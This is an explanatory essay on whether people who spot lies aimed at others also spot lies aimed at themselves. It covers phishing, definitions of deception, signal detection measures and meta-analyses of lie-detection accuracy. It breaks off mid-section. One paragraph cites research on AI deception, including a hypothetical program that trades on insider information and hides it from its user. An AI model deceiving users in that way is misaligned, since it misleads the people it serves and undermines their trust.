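# Does skill at detecting deception aimed at others carry over to deception aimed at oneself?

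## What it would mean for the skill to carry over

Deception detection is the ability to distinguish lies, frauds and other attempts to mislead from honest communication. Psychologists usually measure it by showing people recorded statements or sample messages and asking which ones are deceptive. The people taking these tests are bystanders, who don't risk losing money or trusting the wrong person if they answer incorrectly. In ordinary life, the target of a lie needs the ability most, and being good at detecting lies as a bystander may or may not help someone detect lies aimed at them.

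Suppose a woman's friend shows her an email that appears to come from his bank. She sees at once that it is a fraud because the sender's address is wrong and the link leads to a strange site. A month later, she gets a very similar email about her own account and types in her password.

In *A Sneaky Phish Just Grabbed my Mailchimp Mailing List* (2025), the security specialist Troy Hunt describes a real case close to this one. Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that warns people when their data turns up in a breach, and he discusses scams on the radio every Monday when he is at home. In March 2025 he woke up jet-lagged in London to an email that led him to think he could no longer send his newsletter through Mailchimp. He followed the link and entered his password and a one-time code, and the page hung. Moments later he realized the email was a scam and changed his password on the real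 site, but the attackers already had a mailing list of about 16,000 records.

Hunt adds that he had received many similar emails before and recognised them early, so he had often resisted deception aimed at himself. He attributes the lapse largely to tiredness. His case shows that experts can still be fooled, but not whether he fell for this email because he was its target.

### What counts as deception

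The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to believe something that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A lie that nobody believes therefore does not count as deception. Some philosophers widen the definition to include keeping a person in a false belief that they would otherwise have dropped, which is much of what a long-running fraud involves.

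Deception does not require a false statement. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers, truthfully, that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. Checking her answer for accuracy would not reveal the deception, so the skill at issue is wider than fact-checking. It is the ability to notice that someone is steering you towards a false conclusion, by whatever means.

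Philosophers disagree about whether deception requires intent. Many hold that it does, and use "mislead" for everything else. If Steffi wrongly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, she has given him a false belief, but on this view she has not deceived him. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue instead that a state is deceptive if its function is to misinform. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, extends this idea to people and concludes that deception can be unintended but never accidental. One of his examples is a crayfish whose large claws contain little muscle. The claws have the function of misleading, even though the crayfish does not plan to mislead.

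The functional definition is practical for researchers who study AI systems because they can use it without settling whether a program can intend anything. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, sets intention aside and considers whether a system's signals lead a receiver to form false beliefs and to act in ways that benefit the system. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, also reserves a stricter term, "deceit", for output that misrepresents what the system knows, with intent both to mislead and to achieve an objective. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the result looks like a plan to cheat and cover it up, although the program did not choose the cover-up for its effect on anybody.

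The broader definition is more useful to the person being deceived, because a false belief about a bank account does the same harm whether or not anyone intended it. Deception here means causing someone to hold or keep a false belief through behaviour whose aim or function is to do that. This excludes honest mistakes and the coins. Intent may still affect how people detect deception, since a judge who looks for a motive has less to go on when nobody has one.

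### Target and onlooker

A target is the person whose belief or action the deceiver is trying to change. An onlooker judges the same message or exchange but is not the one it is meant to deceive. The distinction depends on whom the deceiver means to deceive, not on who is present or being spoken to, as a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Mickey and Danny both believe that the F.B.I. is listening to their telephone call. Mickey tells Danny that the pick-up is at midnight tomorrow, hoping to send the agents to the wrong place. The agents are the targets, and Danny is not, even though Mickey is speaking to him.

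Similarly, a lying witness in court answers the lawyer's questions but is trying to deceive the jury. A deceiver also doesn't need to know who his targets are. Hunt saw no sign that his attackers had singled him out, but everyone who received that email about their own account was a target. A friend reading it over Hunt's shoulder would have been an onlooker, despite seeing the same words.

When deception has a function but no intention behind it, "trying" has to mean, more loosely, that the behaviour works by changing this person's belief. Krstić goes further and argues that deception need not be directed at anyone. If he is right, some people are deceived without being anyone's target.

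### Noticing, saying and acting

"Seeing through" a trick can mean noticing that something is off, being ready to call it a lie, or refusing to go along, and a person can easily do one of these without the others. A dinner guest may be sure that his host's story is invented and say nothing. A customer may tell her bank that a payment seems odd and then make it anyway. Someone who never opens links in emails is safe from many frauds without noticing any of them.

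Hunt's account contains several of these gaps. His password manager, which normally fills in his login details, left the boxes empty on the fake page. He carried on because many genuine companies register customers at one web address and log them in at another. The mail program on his phone had hidden the sender's address. His computer displayed it, and he later found it glaringly obvious, but by then he had already decided to log in. He clearly recognized the fraud just after he logged in.

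In *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016) separately score "detection", deciding whether an email is fraudulent, and "behavior", deciding what to do with it. This separation is a sensible precaution for the whole subject, because onlookers are mostly asked for a verdict, while the harm to a target comes from what he does. A gap between people's scores as onlookers and as targets might therefore reflect the change of question more than the change of role.

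### Discrimination and threshold

Even a plain verdict of "lie" or "truth" depends on both the judge's discrimination and the judge's threshold. Discrimination is how well the judge tells lies from truths, regardless of the judge's general readiness to believe. Threshold is how much suspicion the judge needs before calling something a lie. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, measures the two separately. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) includes lie detection among the theory's applications, with lies as the "signal" and truths as the "noise".

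The theory starts from the assumption that every statement strikes the judge as more or less suspicious. Lies on average strike harder, but there is a lot of scatter, so some truths sound shifty and some lies sound fine. The judge settles on a cut-off and calls everything above it a lie. Two proportions then describe the whole performance. The hit rate, H, is the share of lies that the judge calls lies. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of truths that the judge calls lies. From these come the measures of discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), and of threshold, c:

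d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell lies from truths at all, and larger values mean that the two strike the judge more differently. A c of 0 is neutral. When c is positive the judge needs a lot of convincing before calling anything a lie, and when it is negative the judge cries "lie" readily. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the reading.)

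Suppose that Ruth and Omar each sort 100 fraudulent and 100 genuine emails. The numbers are invented.

| Judge | Frauds called fraud | Genuine emails called fraud | d′ | c | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 84 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.50 | 67% |
| Omar | 31 | 7 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 62% |

Ruth catches 84 frauds and Omar 31, but they are equally good at telling fraud from honest mail. If Omar adopted Ruth's threshold, he would catch about as many frauds as she does, but he would also accuse half of the honest senders. Ruth's higher overall percentage correct makes her look like the better judge. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same point with two people who score 84% and 74% correct on a memory test but have the same d′ of 2.0.

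Omar's positive c is an instance of truth bias, the tendency to judge more statements true than a neutral judge would. This bias need not be a fault. If nearly all of Omar's mail is honest, and each false accusation loses him a customer, his threshold may suit him well. People do adjust their thresholds to how serious an error would be. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that juries need less evidence to convict when the sentence is light. A low threshold for judging statements false isn't complete protection either, because a suspicious person can be deceived by the truth. In an old joke about two railway travellers, Pavel truthfully tells the distrustful Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, so that Trofim will conclude that he is really going to Minsk.

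If people catch fewer lies as targets than as onlookers, they may have become worse at telling lies from truths. Or they may tell them apart as well as before but need more suspicion before saying so, perhaps because accusing someone to his face is harder than ticking a box about a stranger. Both would lower the hit rate, so separating the two explanations requires the false-alarm rate, which is how often people call a truth a lie. The remedies also differ, since a warning to be more careful might shift the threshold without improving discrimination. The same calculation works for actions, with "left the email alone" replacing "called it a fraud", but one person can have quite different thresholds for speaking and for acting.

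The measure d′ is independent of threshold only if the impressions made by lies and by truths both follow normal curves with the same spread. Otherwise, a shift in threshold alone will look like a change in discrimination. Researchers can check this assumption with graded ratings of suspicion, but not with yes-or-no verdicts.

### Level and rank

The skill could carry over in level, meaning that people detect deception as well when they are its targets as when they are onlookers. It could also carry over in rank, meaning that the people who do best as onlookers also do best as targets. Either can hold without the other, as in this example of four invented people. The first column of scores gives each person's d′ as an onlooker, and the other two give their d′ as a target in two imaginary worlds.

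| Person | As onlooker | As target, if only rank carries over | As target, if only level carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Bo | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Dan | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Average | 1.25 | 0.55 | 1.25 |

Where only rank carries over, Ana is still the best of the four, but her d′ has halved. With a neutral threshold that takes her from catching 84% of lies to catching 69%, while her false alarms rise from 16% to 31%. Where only level carries over, the group does as well as ever and the old scores are useless for prediction: their correlation with the new ones is exactly zero. (Level is a claim about the average. If each person kept precisely the same score, the ranking would survive as a matter of course.)

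Which sense matters depends on who is asking. An employer choosing one of the four to approve payments needs to know whether rank carries over. A public body that wants to know how far laboratory results understate the danger to the public needs to know whether level does. The woman who spotted the fraudulent email sent to her friend, and takes this as a sign that she would spot one sent to her, is assuming that both carry over.

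Level and rank require different evidence. To test level, a researcher can randomly assign people to be targets or onlookers of the same lies and truths, then compare the two groups' average d′ and c. Different people can fill the two roles, as in experiments that compare a liar's conversation partner with people watching the conversation. Testing rank requires the same people to serve in both roles, with enough messages in each to give every person a reliable score. Short tests produce noisy scores, which weaken the correlation between roles, so a weak correlation may mean only that the tests were too short.

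Studies of fraud often pair a recognition test, in which people know they are sorting genuine messages from deceptive ones, with a field test, in which people receive a simulated deception without being told which message it is. The two tests differ in more than whether the person is the target. People taking the recognition test have been warned and give a verdict, whereas people in the field test have had no warning and either act on the message or don't. A field test that sends each person a single fake is useful for showing who clicked, but it can't give a d′ for any individual. Each person's hit rate is 0 or 1, for which z is infinite, and there is no false-alarm rate unless the researcher also tracks how people treat genuine mail.

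Stories of deceived experts like Hunt are weaker evidence on either point. They show that a person with a strong record can be deceived, but not how often this happens, because nobody counts the experts who deleted the same email.

Comparing people's ranks also requires that they differ in skill as onlookers. If nearly everyone is about equally bad at telling lies from truths, and average accuracy in the laboratory is only a little above chance, then their ranking on a test may be mostly luck, with no skill to carry over.

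## Is there a general skill at spotting lies?

Psychologists have tested how well people tell lies from truths since the 1940s, and on average people do poorly. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 published and unpublished reports in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 strangers. In a typical study, 41 people each judged whether 16 statements, each just under a minute long, were true or false, with no training, equipment or chance to check anything. Across the studies, judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

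The average d′ was 0.24. Ruth and Omar, the invented email-sorters, each had a d′ of about 1, so they were much better at their task than most people are at spotting lies. The average threshold, c, works out at about 0.17, a mild truth bias. Studies differed mainly in threshold, so in those where judges caught more of the lies, they also tended to disbelieve more of the truths.

Bond and DePaulo warn against dismissing the ability altogether. Judges rate truths as more honest than lies by about 0.4 standard deviations, a larger effect than about 60% of those that social psychologists study. But this measure is relative to how much judges vary, so a small edge over guessing can produce a fairly large effect if they vary little.

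Nearly all of these people were onlookers. The speaker was talking to the judge in only 33 of the 384 groups of judges, so the 54% is much better evidence about onlookers than about targets.

### Experts and individual differences

Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which non-experts judged the same statements as experts who hear lies at work, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. Across 20 comparisons, the average difference was d = −0.025, a fortieth of a standard deviation in favour of the non-experts, with a 95% interval from −0.105 to 0.055. (This d is the gap between two group averages, and is a different measure from d′.) Any advantage from experience on tests of this kind is probably tiny.

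In looser comparisons across the whole literature, experts were right 54.5% of the time and everyone else 53.3%, but the gap mostly disappeared once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies. Experts in those comparisons also believed fewer statements, 52% against 56%, which could mean that experience makes people more suspicious but no better at telling lies from truths. However, the studies that used the same statements for both groups found no reliable difference in suspicion either.

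A few gifted people could still go unnoticed in the averages for whole professions. Bond and DePaulo (2008), in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, looked for them in 247 samples of judges. Such people are hard to identify because luck alone makes scores vary. Someone whose true accuracy is 54% should get eight or nine out of 16 statements right, but could easily get six or eleven. If everyone had exactly that accuracy, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

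Bond and DePaulo therefore estimated how much spread random measurement error would produce and subtracted it from the spread they observed. The remaining standard deviation in ability was less than one percentage point. The best judges scored no higher than chance would predict among so many people. Judges differed more in how readily they believed others than in ability, and the outcome depended most on how credible the speaker was. The psychologist Maureen O'Sullivan objected to the analysis, as did Pigott and Wu on statistical grounds, and Bond and DePaulo published a reply to both.

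If people's true ability to spot lies has a standard deviation of only one percentage point, ordinary lie-detection tests make it almost impossible to detect whether those who are better at spotting lies told to others are also better at spotting lies told to them. On a 16-statement test, ability would account for about one part in 156 of the variance in scores, and luck for nearly all the rest. Even if everyone kept exactly the same rank as onlooker and as target, their scores on two such tests would correlate at about 0.006. Each person would have to judge roughly 2,500 statements before ability explained half of the variance.

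People do differ in how readily they believe others, and this tendency is more likely than skill to carry over. Someone who is more suspicious than most as an onlooker may well be more suspicious than most as a target. In a study that counted only the lies people caught, this would look just like a skill that carried over.

### The "wizards"

O'Sullivan and her colleague Paul Ekman believed that a small number of people are exceptionally good at spotting lies. In *A Few Can Catch a Liar*, Ekman's group showed participants videotapes of people lying or telling the truth about their opinions, and reported high accuracy among two law-enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists. O'Sullivan and Ekman then looked for outstanding individuals, whom they called wizards.

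In *Wizards of Lie Detection*, Ekman recalls showing tens of thousands of people a test with ten speakers, half of them lying. Only about 5% did better than chance. The first wizard he met, J.J. Newberry, was responsible for training officers at the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms and scored 90%. The Vindicator's newspaper report *TEST OF TRUTH If sleeping dogs lie, wizards will spot it* counts 14 people who were more than 80% accurate on all three of the researchers' tests and 17 who were that accurate on two.

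In 2007 Bond and Uysal replied that chance could explain these results. With ten speakers, someone who tosses a coin for each will get nine or ten right about once in 93 attempts, so among 10,000 coin-tossers more than a hundred would equal Newberry's score. Doing well on three tests is much harder, but a person with the ordinary accuracy of 54% would still get at least eight out of ten on three such tests in a row about once in 1,400 attempts. The number of wizards therefore proves little unless one also knows how many people tried each test and how the researchers chose them. O'Sullivan answered that Bond and Uysal had misrepresented that procedure.

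Charles Bond later criticised two of the group's publications. In *Scoring and reporting*, the group complained that he was accusing them of incompetence in one case and of suppressing data in the other, and rejected both charges as a "tortured re-interpretation" of an unpublished manuscript.

A better test is to retest the high scorers, since people who scored well by luck are unlikely to do so again. Gary Bond (2008), a different researcher with the same surname, did this in *Deception Detection Expertise*, showing students and law-enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons. Two correctional officers scored above 80% in the first assessment and 90% in the second. They distinguished lies from truths well and showed little bias toward either answer.

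This is much stronger evidence of talent than a single high score, but it comes from two people. Both worked in corrections, and may have known well how people with criminal records talk when they are telling the truth. O'Sullivan, who argues that exceptional lie-catchers exist, also found that some of them are good only at certain kinds of lie. She told The Vindicator that therapists did well on lies about feelings and opinions but poorly on a lie about a crime, while police officers did well on crime and opinions but poorly on feelings.

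Ekman still believes that training could turn most people into wizards within a week, though he also says the research is unfinished. His website sells training in reading facial expressions.

### Wrong cues or weak cues

The two common explanations for why people are so bad at spotting lies are that they look for the wrong signs and that liars give very few signs. If the first is right, anyone who knew the right signs should be noticeably better than most people.

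People hold some poor theories about liars, which makes the first explanation sound plausible. In 51 of 58 countries surveyed, the most common belief about liars was that they avoid eye contact, which they don't. But Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, found that people rely on this belief less than they claim to. Eye contact was only weakly related to whom they disbelieved (a correlation of −0.15). They were much more likely to disbelieve someone who seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). They also tended to disbelieve statements with little detail, and lies do contain slightly less detail than true statements.

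Hartwig and Bond separated the two explanations with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to describe how people judge things they can't observe directly. The model splits accuracy, here the correlation between lying and being judged a liar, into three factors. One is how well the available cues predict lying. Another is how well the same cues predict the judge's verdicts, which is roughly a measure of how consistent the judge is. The last is how closely the judge's way of using the cues matches the best way of using them. If the errors in the two sets of predictions are unrelated, accuracy is simply the product of the three:

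0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The table sets these figures beside averages from studies of human judgement on other subjects.

| | Judging lies | Judging other things |
|---|---|---|
| How well cues predict the truth | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| How well cues predict the verdict | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Match between the two | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.21 | 0.56 |

People who judge lies use the cues in about the right way, but the cues are poor. A perfectly consistent judge who weighted every cue correctly would still reach an accuracy of only 0.36. If the judges stayed as they are and the cues were as informative as they are elsewhere, accuracy would rise to about 0.47. The match of 0.93 should be treated with some caution because Hartwig and Bond calculated it from the other figures instead of measuring it. If the errors are slightly related, as they are in other fields, the match falls to between 0.73 and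 0.86, which is still far too high for wrong cues to be the main problem.

The cues also look weaker as evidence accumulates. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, compared successive reviews and found that the estimated difference in vocal pitch between liars and truth-tellers fell from 2.26 standard deviations in 1981 to 0.21 in 2003. The 2003 estimate for eye contact, based on 32 studies, was 0.01.

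This means the tiny differences between judges may reflect a lack of clues rather than similar ability. Wine tasters given plain water and asked to name the vineyard would all do about equally badly, however much their palates differed. People might differ a good deal in their ability to catch liars if the liars gave them more to go on.

### Questions and context

An interviewer's questions can make lies easier to detect. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (2014), Levine, Clare and colleagues had an expert conduct 33 interviews, and he judged every one correctly. They then showed the tapes to 136 students, who asked no questions of their own but still judged 79.1% correctly, far above the usual 54%. Much of the expert's skill must therefore have been in drawing out answers that other people could judge too.

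Jarrett (2014) explains in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* that Levine's team objects to nearly all earlier studies because they made the judge a passive spectator. But according to *Active Deception Detection*, merely interacting with suspects or asking them questions works about as well as watching them. The methods that do help include gathering facts to check the story against and encouraging people to admit the truth.

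Another method is to hold evidence back. Suppose an interviewer knows that a man's pass opened the office door at nine. If she mentions this at once, he can invent an innocent reason for being there, but a liar who is first asked where he was then may say he was at home. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) reports accuracy of up to 77% for expert questioning, and 85% when the questioner withholds evidence in this way.

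Knowing why a person might lie is sometimes enough to detect the lie. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) created an incentive that predicted who would lie and told some judges about it. Those judges, who also had the speaker's behaviour to go on, were almost perfect at spotting lies. The researchers had designed the incentive to be revealing, so the result shows how useful a motive can be when it largely determines whether people lie. Many real motives are less decisive, and fraudsters take care to hide theirs.

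Spotting lies in ordinary life seems to be closer to this detective work than to the laboratory test. In 2002 Park, Levine and colleagues asked people how they had discovered a lie. According to Bond and DePaulo, people rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. They found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else.

These results support a skill at getting information out of people more than a skill at reading them. That skill may well vary from person to person, but the usual tests can't measure it because the judge can't question anyone. The experiments with skilled interviewers are also limited, because the interviewer knows from the start that the job is to find out who is lying, whereas a target usually has to suspect something before any of these methods are useful.

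### Are good liars good detectors?

One group of researchers has found signs that people do differ in how well they spot lies when they face the liar in person. *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) describes a game the group had run with 51 adults, who sat in circles of five or six strangers. The players first filled in a survey of their opinions, for example on whether to ban smoking in public places. On each turn, a card told one player to argue for their real opinion or for the opposite one. The player spoke for about 20 seconds, and the others marked the statement as truth or lie. The most believable player and the most accurate judge each won £50.

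Players who lied well also tended to detect lies well, and the link did not seem to depend on intelligence or on how well they understood emotions. *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, by the same group, found the same link. Two earlier studies, neither of which involved live interaction, had found no reliable link, though one came close.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ability barely varies. Each player judged at least 40 statements. If true ability had a standard deviation of only one percentage point, scores from 40 judgements could not correlate with anything at much more than 0.13. With 51 players, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant by the usual test. Either the players differed much more in ability than Bond and DePaulo's judges did, or something else produced the correlation. Perhaps the keener players tried harder at both tasks.

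The live game may also have given judges a better cue. Players took longer to start speaking when they were about to lie, and the judges appear to have used this delay, though good liars could hide it. The average difference in response delay between lies and truths was only 0.02 standard deviations across the 32 studies that measured it in the 2003 review Levine cites.

The judges in this game were also players. The speaker was trying to fool them, and they could lose a prize if they judged wrongly, so they were closer to targets than onlookers. The experiment is therefore some evidence that targets differ in skill. It cannot show whether the same people would also have been the best onlookers, because nobody judged without also playing.

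### Reading people and knowing a subject

Auditors were among the experts who did no better than anyone else at judging strangers' statements, but this doesn't mean they are no better at spotting falsified accounts. An auditor doesn't need to read anyone's face to notice that two invoices have the same number, or that a supplier's address is also an employee's home. Someone with no training may see nothing odd in the same papers.

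Email fraud is similar. A sender's address that doesn't belong to the bank is a far stronger clue than a slightly higher voice, but it only helps people who know which part of the address to look at. Some people know this and many don't, so scores on tests of spotting fraudulent email can differ widely for reasons other than luck. This knowledge is narrow, and someone who is expert at spotting fraudulent email may be only average at judging a job applicant. But a reasonably long test can rank people reliably, so researchers can check whether those who score highest are also the hardest to fool.

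## Being lied to compared with watching someone else be lied to

To test whether people detect lies aimed at themselves as well as they detect lies aimed at others, researchers can have one person lie to another while a third watches, then ask both listeners what they believed. Both hear the same words, so a difference between their answers should come from their roles. Several researchers who ran such experiments wanted to test a theory which implies that the target should do worse than the onlooker.

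### Why a conversation might help the liar

The communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon set out interpersonal deception theory, an account of lying in conversation, in full in 1996. In much of the earlier research, people had lied in an uninterrupted speech to a panel or a camera. Buller and Burgoon argued that lying works differently when the liar and the target talk to each other, and that the liar gains more from the difference. Burgoon, Buller and Floyd (2001), in *Does Participation Affect Deception Success?*, give several reasons for this.

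The target of a lie in conversation has to listen, think of a reply, judge when to speak, keep the topic going and make a decent impression, all at the same time. This leaves little attention for wondering whether the last answer made sense, whereas an onlooker is free to concentrate on that.

The liar can also watch how the target reacts and adjust the lie. If a wife frowns when her husband says he was working late, he can add a detail about a broken printer. She may even help him by asking whether it was the deadline he mentioned last week, so that he only has to agree. Burgoon and colleagues call such targets unwitting accomplices. Liars can only adjust in this way if they can tell when someone doubts them, and some evidence suggests they can. Burgoon, Buller and colleagues (1995), in *Interpersonal Deception*, made some interviewers suspicious of the person they were about to question,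 and found that people perceived the suspicion when it was there.

Finally, people who have just had a conversation tend to feel more connected to each other and to judge each other more leniently than an outsider would.

Conversation takes effort for liars too, because they have to invent a story while keeping up their side of the talk. Burgoon and colleagues accept that this may make lies clumsier at first, but they expect liars to recover as the conversation settles into a familiar rhythm.

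These explanations need different tests. If effort is the problem, targets should be worse at telling lies from truths than onlookers who watch the same conversation. If the problem is that liars adjust, onlookers see the improved lie too and should be fooled almost as often. The test should then compare lies told in conversation with lies told outside one. Rapport could raise the target's threshold for calling something a lie without changing how well the target tells lies from truths.

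### Experiments on the theory

Buller, Strzyzewski and Hunsaker (1991), in an earlier paper also called *Interpersonal Deception*, compared targets with onlookers directly. Interviewers questioned people who either lied or told the truth, and 50 onlookers each watched recordings of two of these interviews. The interviewers believed the speakers more than the onlookers did and were less accurate.

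The researchers told only some of the judges about the deception. Among the uninformed judges, onlookers relied on more accurate cues than interviewers did. The informed judges relied on misleading signs, which interviewers took from the face and onlookers from the voice.

Dunbar, Ramirez and Burgoon (2003), in *The Effects of Participation on the Ability to Judge Deceit*, also found that people who took part in a conversation judged the speaker more leniently than observers did and were less accurate at detecting deception.

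Both results fit the theory. But if the accuracy measure gives extra weight to lies, lower accuracy among more trusting people is hard to interpret, because they would score worse even if they could distinguish lies from truths just as well as others.

This problem is easiest to see in a 2001 experiment by Burgoon and colleagues, which tested the effect of conversation itself. They recruited 64 students and paired each with another student of the same sex. Half of the pairs were friends and the rest were strangers. One student in each pair answered questions from a set of cards, on subjects such as a recent mistake or the most unpleasant job they had done. A small coloured number on some cards was the signal to give something less than the whole truth. Each speaker answered two of the main questions truthfully and two deceptively.

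In half the pairs, the two students discussed each question. In the other half, the speaker went through all the answers while the partner listened without speaking. The partners did not know that anyone would be lying, and they had instructions to keep the interaction flowing smoothly. All the partners were targets, so the experiment compares targets who conversed with targets who only listened.

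Conversation made the lies sound better. Partners rated how clear, complete and fluent the answers were on a seven-point scale. When the speaker had talked alone, truthful answers averaged 5.03 and deceptive ones 4.57. After a discussion, the averages were 5.27 and 5.26, which nearly eliminated a difference that might have exposed the liars. This is good evidence that liars benefit from conversation, although some of the benefit may have come from partners rating people more generously after talking with them.

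The evidence that partners detected fewer lies is weaker. Partners rated how truthful each answer was from 0 to 10, speakers rated their own answers on the same scale, and the partner's error was the gap between the two ratings. Errors were largest when a discussion began with lies, but this pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Speakers may also have told milder lies in discussions than in speeches. Their ratings of their own truthful and deceptive answers differed by 6.05 points in discussions and 7.65 in speeches, though the difference between discussions and speeches could be chance (p = 0.12).

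The error score also mixes discrimination with threshold. Speakers rated their truthful answers 9.62 on average and their deceptive answers 2.35. A partner who couldn't tell the two apart and rated every answer 7.6 would be off by about 2 points on truths and a little over 5 on lies. The real partners' average errors ranged from 1.4 to 2.5 on truths and from 4.6 to 6.0 on lies. A partner who became more trusting would make bigger errors on lies and smaller ones on truths, even if their discrimination didn't change.

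The partners had also watched recordings of two of the answers before they gave their ratings, so they could consider those answers as an onlooker would, without having to keep a conversation going. If targets missed lies mainly because of the effort of talking, the recordings should have helped somewhat.

Friends of the speaker were no better or worse than strangers at detecting deception, even though they felt more rapport and trust.

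These experiments may also provide less independent evidence than they seem to. Burgoon and colleagues mention that Ramirez, Dunbar and Burgoon had used this same experiment in 2000 to compare the partners with outside observers. If the 2003 paper reports that comparison, the two publications describe one set of conversations.

### The pooled results

Bond and DePaulo checked the theory against a wider set of studies. They found 11 (the accompanying table lists 10) in which researchers varied whether the judge was the person being spoken to or a third party. The people being spoken to did slightly better, rating truths as more honest than lies by 0.286 standard deviations, compared with 0.209 for third parties. The difference was not significant (Z = 1.41, where the usual threshold is 1.96).

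In the table, the targets' advantage is 0.081 standard deviations (95% interval −0.013 to 0.175), so on these figures any real advantage for onlookers would have to be tiny. The interval may be too narrow, because this way of pooling results assumes that all the studies are estimating the same value. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with a general rule that targets are worse at telling lies from truths. Any studies in which onlookers did clearly better must be offset by others in which targets did as well or better.

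In five studies that measured readiness to believe, however, targets judged speakers to be more truthful than onlookers did, by 0.26 standard deviations. This difference was clearly significant (Z = 4.10).

When Bond and DePaulo compared separate studies, onlookers who watched a conversation were right 54.06% of the time and targets 52.27%. This gap could reflect differences between the studies, because the judges were mostly hearing different lies from different people. For example, if researchers who stage live conversations use subtler lies than researchers who show recordings, targets would look worse even if their role made no difference.

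The estimate for targets is also imprecise. It comes from 18 groups of judges, compared with 189 for onlookers, and its margin of error of 1.68 points is almost as large as the 1.79-point gap. Bond and DePaulo adjusted for six other features of the studies, including whether speakers had time to prepare and whether they had a reason to want to be believed. The adjustment reduced the gap to 1.22 points but couldn't remove differences that nobody had recorded. Studies that compare both roles within the same experiment are better evidence because they avoid most of this problem.

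The same comparison also counts against the idea that liars benefit from adjusting to their listener. People who judged speakers who had lied alone or in front of a passive observer were right 52.56% of the time. Onlookers who watched a conversation did slightly better, although they should have done worse if conversation makes lies more convincing. Controlling for the other features barely changed this. Perhaps the questions in a conversation bring out useful information, which onlookers can use without having to talk themselves. These are still comparisons between separate studies, so they need as much caution as the ones that seemed to favour the theory.

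### How many lies targets miss

Bond and DePaulo's averages also make it possible to estimate how many lies each group catches. Let T be the share of truths that people believe, L the share of lies that they catch, A their overall accuracy and P the share of all statements that they judge true. If half of the statements are lies, then:

A = ½(T + L)

P = ½(T + 1 − L)

Adding the two equations gives the share of truths believed, and subtracting the second from the first gives the share of lies caught:

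T = A + P − ½

L = A − P + ½

For the targets, the unadjusted figures give L = 0.5227 − 0.6532 + 0.5, or about 37%. The table shows the other results, along with the d′ and c calculated from them.

| | Accuracy (A) | Judged true (P) | Truths believed (T) | Lies caught (L) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets, unadjusted | 52.27% | 65.32% | 68% | 37% | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Onlookers, unadjusted | 54.06% | 55.51% | 60% | 49% | 0.21 | 0.14 |
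| Targets, adjusted | 52.75% | 61.60% | 64% | 41% | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Onlookers, adjusted | 53.97% | 56.27% | 60% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Targets catch about 12 fewer lies in every hundred than onlookers do, or about seven fewer after adjustment. They miss more lies mainly because they are more likely to believe any statement, true or false. This difference in P accounts for more than four-fifths of the gap, both before and after adjustment. The rest comes from targets' slightly lower accuracy, which did not appear in the studies that varied the role directly.

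These figures are approximate because accuracy (A) and the share judged true (P) come from partly different samples. For targets, A comes from 18 groups of judges and P from 13; for onlookers, the numbers are 189 and 128. A few studies also used unequal numbers of lies and truths, which the formulas don't allow for.

The targets' greater trust is not necessarily a mistake. Compared with onlookers, they miss about 12 more of every hundred lies but wrongly doubt about eight fewer of every hundred truths. If both errors are equally bad, then on the unadjusted figures targets make fewer mistakes overall whenever less than about 41% of what they hear is false. The share of lies in most people's conversations is probably well below that. The trade-off is much worse for someone on the phone to a fraudster, since believing one lie could do more harm than doubting a great many honest callers.

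Targets discriminated about as well as onlookers, but both groups were close to guessing, so the targets had very little skill to lose. Someone with a d′ of 2 as an onlooker might drop to 1 when a lie is aimed at him, and we couldn't detect that drop in experiments on people with a d′ of about 0.2. We also can't learn much from these experiments about whether the people who detect lies best as onlookers also do so as targets, because the researchers usually put different people in the two roles.

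### Asking the questions

Targets have one obvious advantage over onlookers: they can ask questions. Many experimenters removed most of this advantage by giving the interviewer a script. *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005) describes an experiment in which Hartwig and her colleagues let experienced police officers ask whatever they liked.

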